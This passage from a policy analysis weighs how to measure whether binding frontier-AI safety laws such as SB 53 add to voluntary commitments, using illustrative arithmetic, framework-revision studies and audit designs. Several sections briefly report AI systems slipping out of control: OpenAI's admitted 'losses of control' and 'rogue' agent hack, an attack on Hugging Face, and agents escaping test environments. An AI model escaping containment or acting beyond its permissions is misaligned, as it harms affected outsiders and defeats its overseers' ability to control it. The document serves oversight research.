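| 1. Audits by an auditor the developer doesn't choose | Accurate reports on conduct that officials can't see | Randomised experiment in Gujarat, where serious penalties already existed | Auditors can judge safety work about as well as they measure pollution |
| 2. Power to demand information, with technical staff to use it | A way to check the developer's claims | Indirect, from both Gujarat studies | A small staff can get useful answers from a much larger company |
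| 3. Minimum content for frameworks | Firmer promises and more visible breaches | British disclosure laws, which differed in several ways | Officials can choose good requirements and keep them current |
| 4. Protected whistleblowing | Reports of breaches that managers hide | Employees exposed about one in six corporate frauds in one study | AI staff will come forward without a reward |
| 5. Inspections | Direct checks by the government | Randomised studies, with good results in American workplaces and weak ones in Gujarat | Inspectors will know which decisions to examine |
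| 6. Incident reporting | Knowledge of failures after they happen | A small fall in identity theft after leaks of personal data | Confidential reports will also change conduct |
| 7. Publicity | Little until officials have a finding to announce | Strong evidence from OSHA's press releases | Developers fear the reaction as much as other employers do |
| 8. Penalties scaled to turnover | Little against hidden breaches | Much larger potential fines reduced violations modestly | Officials will impose large fines |
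| 9. Orders that change conduct or stop a release | Little until officials know of a danger | Suggestive, from the plants that risked closure in Gujarat | Officials can act before the harm occurs |

If a law already had a reliable way to detect breaches, publicity, large penalties and orders would move to the top of the ranking, because officials would have breaches to publicise and punish. Gujarat's audits reduced pollution only at plants that risked a serious penalty, so a law with good audits and a trivial fine might produce accurate reports without changing anyone's conduct.

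The existing laws therefore need different changes. Illinois has audits but lets developers choose the auditor, and its fines are small. California would gain more from audits or a power to demand test results than from a larger fine alone. The EU already has strong powers to demand information, impose large fines and withdraw a model, so its results will depend mostly on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff and is willing to use those powers.

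## How the benefit of binding over voluntary rules can be assessed

That ranking relies on evidence from other fields because nobody has yet measured how a binding law affects the conduct of frontier AI developers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect companies' risk management or actual harm. Researchers can still prepare now by saving companies' documents, because many of the useful comparisons need records from before a law takes effect and companies sometimes withdraw them.

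### What to compare

Legislatures can usually add a law to existing voluntary commitments. California, for example, passed SB 53 after the largest developers had already made such commitments. The useful comparison is therefore between commitments plus a law and commitments plus the threat of a law, taking into account the drawbacks of each.

What developers did in the year before a law is a poor guide to what they would have done without it. Suppose promises removed 15 percent of the risk in 2025, and promises plus a law removed 16 percent in 2026. Without the law, growing competition might have weakened the promises, as Anthropic suggested in its letter supporting SB 53, and cut the 2026 figure to 10 percent. The law would then have raised the figure by six percentage points. But if a strong threat of legislation would have raised it to 18 percent without the law, the law lowered it by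 two points. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of one point in both cases.

Critics who think a weak law displaces a stronger one compare it with that stronger law rather than with voluntary commitments. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the vetoed SB 1047 would have required, including yearly independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours and, before training began, the ability to shut a model down fully. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 looks weak beside that bill, but the comparison is fair only if something like SB 1047 could have become law.

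### Coverage, depth and compliance

A simple formula breaks the benefit into three parts:

share of risk removed = coverage × depth × compliance

Coverage is the share of the relevant risk that comes from developers the promise or law applies to. Depth is the share of that risk they would remove by complying fully. Compliance is how fully they do comply. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Depth | Compliance | Share of risk removed |
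|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Weak law | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 20% |
| Weak law with less demanding content | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 | About 13% |

The weak law in the second row requires less than the promises but still removes more risk, because it covers more developers and they comply more often. If the law's depth falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the promises remove more risk. The two are equal when the law's depth is about 0.23, which is 0.15 divided by 0.95 × 0.7.

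The same calculation can include costs. If frontier AI caused an expected $10 billion of harm a year, the five extra percentage points in the second row would be worth $500 million a year. The law would be worthwhile if its extra cost to companies, customers and the state, compared with the promises, were less than that.

In the table, the law replaces the promises, but companies can follow the law and still keep their promises. Suppose the developers that made promises, who account for 60 percent of the risk, still remove a quarter of their own risk (0.5 × 0.5), and the law changes only what the other developers do. Those others account for 35 percent of the risk, and the less demanding law removes 14 percent of theirs (0.2 × 0.7). The total risk removed is then about 20 percent instead of 13. This law would do harm only if it led the developers with promises to remove less than about 17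 percent of their own risk, a drop of about a third. Whether a weak law is worse than none may therefore depend mostly on how much it weakens existing promises.

Averages can also mislead when some developers create much more risk than others. If nine of ten developers each create 5 percent of the risk and obey the law fully, while the tenth creates 55 percent and ignores it, compliance is 90 percent by number of companies but only 45 percent by share of risk. Partial compliance may achieve less than the formula implies, because a thief can steal a model's weights through a single gap in security. The three numbers can also affect each other, because a more demanding duty gives companies more reason to breach it.

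Nobody knows the real values, but there is some evidence on coverage and depth. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an updated version of their framework ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the commitments or publish a framework. Voluntary commitments therefore don't cover every company, and a Californian law increases coverage only if it applies to companies like these.

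To assess depth, the same study compares the 12 published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and finds a median score of 18 percent. This score doesn't measure how much risk a framework removes. A framework that scores 18 percent could prevent most of the danger if it contained the few measures that matter, or it could prevent almost none.

### Why the obvious data mislead

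Companies that join a voluntary scheme may already differ from those that don't, just as governments that accept a treaty may already differ from those that don't. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. The paper's explanation is that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Someone comparing signatories with other companies could mistake such a difference for an effect of signing.

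Scores based on public evidence reward disclosure as well as good conduct, which may partly explain the low scores for protecting model weights under the White House commitments. Researchers can also mistake thin disclosure for a breach of law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance examples, labels Mistral's documentation of models from 2023 and 2024 as violating SB 53. California had not passed SB 53 at that time, and the passage the dataset cites is a legislative finding, which imposes no duty.

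A duty to report incidents can make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose developers have 100 incidents a year and the public hears of 10. A new law reduces the total to 80, and the public hears of half of them. The number of publicly known incidents rises from 10 to 40, although the actual number has fallen by a fifth.

One partial remedy is to compare two independent lists, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Say a company discloses 30 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the company's 30, or 40 percent. If they also found 40 percent of all incidents, the total is 50, although the two lists together contain only 38. The true total is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include the conspicuous incidents and miss the quiet ones.

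OpenAI's record suggests that a company can know of many more incidents than the public does. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says the company admitted more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

There are also very few frontier developers. If a law covers three of six developers, there are 20 possible choices of which three it covers. Even if the law does nothing, the three covered developers will be the three that improve most about one time in 20. A study that found this pattern would therefore be only moderately convincing, and real results are seldom that clear.

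Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to judge a law by counting them. If a law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, a considerable achievement, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from about 90 to 92 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law worked. Researchers have to study more frequent events that plausibly affect the risk, such as skipped tests, delayed launches and agents that escape from test environments.

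### Scoring safety frameworks before and after a law

Safety frameworks are the easiest place to start because they are public and companies revise them often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, and whether a reader could have learned this from the company's own account of the revision.

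Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, companies weakened, removed or moved 75 percent. Companies gave some explanation for eight revisions, but did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes in them. For about half of these unclear changes, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. They failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its definitions.

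Zhu also compared revisions from before and after January 1, 2026, to see whether companies left fewer changes unmentioned once SB 53 required them to justify such changes. The table shows the share of changes that the company's account did not clearly identify. The figures for the two companies are calculated from Zhu's counts.

| | Before SB 53 took effect | After SB 53 took effect |
|---|---|---|
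| All revisions with an explanation | 60% (three revisions) | 67% (five revisions) |
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |

Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. That caution is reasonable because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods, and they moved in opposite directions. The comparison also uses Anthropic's voluntary policy, not the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. The compliance framework lists its own changes, but outsiders can't check that list against the three earlier versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them.

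Another weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the documents, and Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and carried out the reliability checks. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed, but not on how clearly the company had announced it.

Zhu measured how openly companies change their promises, not how much the promises require. In its 2026 revision, Meta weakened, removed or moved 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57, but these counts don't show whether the result is stricter. To assess that, researchers could score each new version against fixed criteria. Stelling and colleagues designed their 65 criteria partly for this purpose and keep the method the same over time.

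A good study would use developers without a framework duty as a comparison group. If the average score of large developers rose from 25 to 30 percent after a law, while that of smaller, exempt developers rose from 12 to 15 percent, the study would attribute two percentage points of the increase to the law instead of five. The study should score a company's legal and voluntary documents separately. It would also need several raters, since rankings depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20 percent, while another project, AI Lab Watch, scored Meta at 5 percent and Google DeepMind at 20 percent.

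The main threat to such a study is that much else has changed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18, 2026. They call for the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, widen incident reporting and give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown. Developers may improve their frameworks in 2027 because they expect these rules, and the study would then wrongly attribute the improvement to SB 53.

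If legally binding frameworks gained specific commitments while comparable non-binding documents didn't, that would support the view that a binding duty helps even with little enforcement. If the binding documents became vaguer while the voluntary ones stayed detailed, the law would seem to add only paperwork. To support critics who say the law does harm, the voluntary documents would also have to weaken, and by more than those at similar companies without the duty.

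### Developers above and below the revenue threshold

According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, every frontier developer has basic duties under SB 53, but only those above the $500 million revenue threshold must also follow a framework and publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Comparing developers above and below the threshold would therefore show what these extra duties add, but not the effect of the whole act.

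The study of Britain's pay gap rules could use this method because many employers have close to 250 employees. But perhaps no frontier developer has revenue close to $500 million in a given year, and a company with $50 billion in revenue differs from one with $50 million in almost every way.

A more practical study would follow a single developer as it grows. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2026, the larger duties will apply to it from January 2027. Researchers could compare how many weeks it tested its models in 2026 and 2027, how often it used outside evaluators and whether it published the results. Studying several such companies would help, because a growing company also hires more safety staff and attracts customers who ask harder questions.

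If the developer changed nothing when it became subject to the framework duty, the duty probably added little for companies of that kind. But small developers may already copy the large ones' frameworks, perhaps to reassure customers. In that case, the law affects both groups, and comparing them would not show this shared effect.

### Different start dates

The main duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois start at different times between August 2025 and January 2028. Researchers often use differences in start dates to study state laws, as the study of data breach notices and identity theft did. The method works poorly here because the same few companies sell the same models everywhere, so a developer that writes a framework for California already has most of what New York requires.

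The dates are more useful for studying duties that only one place imposes. New York will cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and researchers could check whether developers investigate incidents faster from 2027. Illinois will require audits, but by then the companies that signed the White House accord should already have outside auditors. The law may therefore not change the number of audits, so researchers should look at whether the audits become stricter and whether the public learns more from them.

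The EU offers a rarer opportunity to study the effect of enforcement, because its duties were binding for a year before the European Commission could impose fines. The change in August 2026 was therefore mainly a change in enforcement. If developers answered the Commission's questions more fully or corrected more problems after that date, enforcement powers probably matter. The main rival explanation for such an improvement is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened only a month earlier. The Commission holds much of the evidence, including each new version of the frameworks of companies that signed its Code of Practice, so it would have to share that evidence or do the study itself.

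Companies often act before a law takes effect, so comparing their behavior just before and after that date can understate the law's effect. In December 2025, Anthropic published its framework for complying with a law that took effect in January 2026. Comparing those two months would show no effect, even if the law was the only reason the framework existed. A safer baseline is the period before the bill looked likely to pass.

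Researchers can also use the timing of political events to test the case for voluntary commitments. If the threat of law keeps companies careful, their promises should become firmer when legislation grows more likely, as it did after the November 2026 elections, and weaker when it grows less likely. Researchers would have to write down beforehand which promises they expected to change, because otherwise they could find some improvement after almost any political event and attribute it to the threat.

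### Incidents that become public later

Lawsuits, journalists and affected companies sometimes reveal incidents that developers had not announced. The state could check whether the developer reported each incident and, if so, whether it met the deadline, which in California is normally 15 days after discovery. These checks would directly measure compliance with a reporting duty whose breaches are otherwise very hard to detect.

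A check on compliance must first establish whether the law required a report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Suppose 40 incidents become public, eight of them meet the legal definition, and developers reported six of those eight on time. Compliance is then 75 percent, but the state received timely reports of only 15 percent of the incidents. A study should give both figures, because the higher one alone would make a narrow law look effective and the lower one alone would make companies that obeyed the law look dishonest.

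OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be an obvious sample. Attorney General Bonta said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If the lawsuit produces that information, independent experts could judge which incidents met SB 53's definition without knowing which ones OpenAI had reported.

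Outsiders can't assess the benefit of binding rules alone, because the reports are confidential. The legislature could let a small number of researchers read the original reports under a duty of secrecy, as statistical agencies often do with tax records.

Incidents that become public are probably not typical, because they tend to affect outsiders and developers have more reason to report an incident they expect to become public. The share reported on time may therefore be lower for hidden incidents. Poor monitoring can also inflate this rate, since the deadline runs from discovery. A high rate would support the view that companies obey even a lightly enforced duty, but if few serious incidents fell within the definition, critics could still argue that the duty achieves little. A low rate would weaken the case for voluntary commitments as well as for binding rules, since developers that ignore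 a legal duty to report are unlikely to volunteer the same information.

### Random checks of companies' claims

A random sample can show how common breaches are, whereas news reports and tips reveal only those that somebody noticed and reported. Officials would list every factual claim in developers' frameworks and model reports, such as "an outside laboratory tested this model for three weeks", choose some at random and ask for the evidence. If they checked 100 out of several thousand claims and found 10 to be false, the share of false claims overall would probably be between 6 and 17 percent.

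Random audits can also measure deterrence. Suppose developers plan 40 releases in a year, and officials pick 20 at random and announce in advance that they will audit them. If developers complete 95 percent of promised tests for those releases and 80 percent for the others, the prospect of an audit probably explains most of the difference. Choosing releases instead of companies gives a larger sample and avoids comparing careful developers with careless ones. The main danger is that a developer moves its best testers to the audited releases, which weakens testing of the others and exaggerates the effect.

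The same method could compare binding and voluntary promises within one company. Auditors might check 50 promises from Anthropic's compliance framework and 50 from its voluntary policy. Companies have good reason to put the easy promises in the binding document, so the auditors would first need to match the promises by difficulty. If the company then kept many more of the binding ones, that would be some evidence that legal force helps.

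California has begun to create the profession that such checks require. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two AI auditing bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A study that relied on these evaluators would therefore need to pay them from public or pooled funds, as in the Gujarat experiment.

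These checks should cover facts, such as whether a test took place, rather than verdicts on safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, explains how hard it is to make test results informative outside the test setting.

If false claims and skipped tests were rare without audits, the case for both voluntary commitments and weakly enforced laws would be stronger. If they were common and audits reduced them sharply, making commitments legally binding would look inadequate on its own, and the debate would shift to who should pay for the audits.

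### Expert estimates and simulations

Legislators will have to decide before most of these studies are complete, but they can ask experts for estimates in the meantime. Experts should preferably estimate coverage, depth and compliance separately, because their answers to a single question about whether a law "works" would not show why they disagree. Two experts might agree that the weak law has coverage of 0.95 and compliance of 0.7 but put its depth at 0.1 and 0.4. One would then expect it to remove about 7 percent of the risk and the other about 27 percent, below and above the 15 percent from promises. Since they differ only on depth, they would learn more by studying what frameworks require than by arguing about fines.

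Experts should also make checkable predictions, such as how many frameworks will contain a numerical limit on a dangerous capability by the end of 2027. Experts whose predictions prove accurate deserve more weight on questions that nobody can check, although their skill may not carry over to those questions. In a related exercise, Stanford Law School rated SB 53 against ten principles, but it assessed the text of the law and didn't estimate how much companies will change.

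Several recent papers propose more systematic methods. One of them, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), recommends stating how each harm arises, where a rule could interrupt it, how the effect might vary and what evidence would distinguish rival explanations. For SB 53, an evaluator might predict that the law works through employees' reports, then check whether employees made any.

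*GPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether automated analysis can predict if a policy will work after it passes. Its pilot dataset has 57 items from 14 fields, including 30 historical cases from areas such as aviation, finance and nuclear policy. That is a small sample for predictions about frontier AI, and the researchers coded the causes of failure in each case themselves. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes simulating many policies to find those that deserve closer study, partly because existing assessments rely on a narrow group of experts. Both methods may help researchers choose what to investigate, but they can't replace records of what developers did, because a simulation that assumes companies obey weakly enforced laws will show those laws to be effective.

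### The value of what a law reveals

A law that changes no company's conduct could still be worthwhile if it helps legislators make a better decision later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 largely on these grounds. Decision theory offers a way to measure this benefit, since it defines the value of information as how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it.

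Suppose a legislature is considering compulsory audits that would cost $300 million. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that developers are hiding serious problems. The audits would prevent $1 billion of harm if so, and none otherwise. Their expected benefit is $400 million, so without more information the legislature should require them and can expect a net gain of $100 million.

If reports under an earlier law were always accurate, the legislature would require audits only when developers were hiding problems. Its expected net gain would then be $280 million (40 percent of $700 million), so the reports would be worth $180 million. If the reports were accurate only 75 percent of the time, they would be worth about $65 million. At 60 percent they would be worth nothing, because even after a reassuring report, the chance of hidden problems would be 31 percent, which is high enough for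 audits to be worth their cost.

Information that is only slightly better than a guess can have no value if it doesn't change any decision. This may be true of California's incident summaries if they are so general that no legislator would change a vote after reading them. The simplest test is to ask legislators, before each summary appears, what finding would change their minds, and then check whether the summary could have contained it.

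An assessment should also credit the law only with information that would not have appeared without it. For example, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during an investigation that led to a suit under general law, so that admission does not count toward the value of SB 53's reports.
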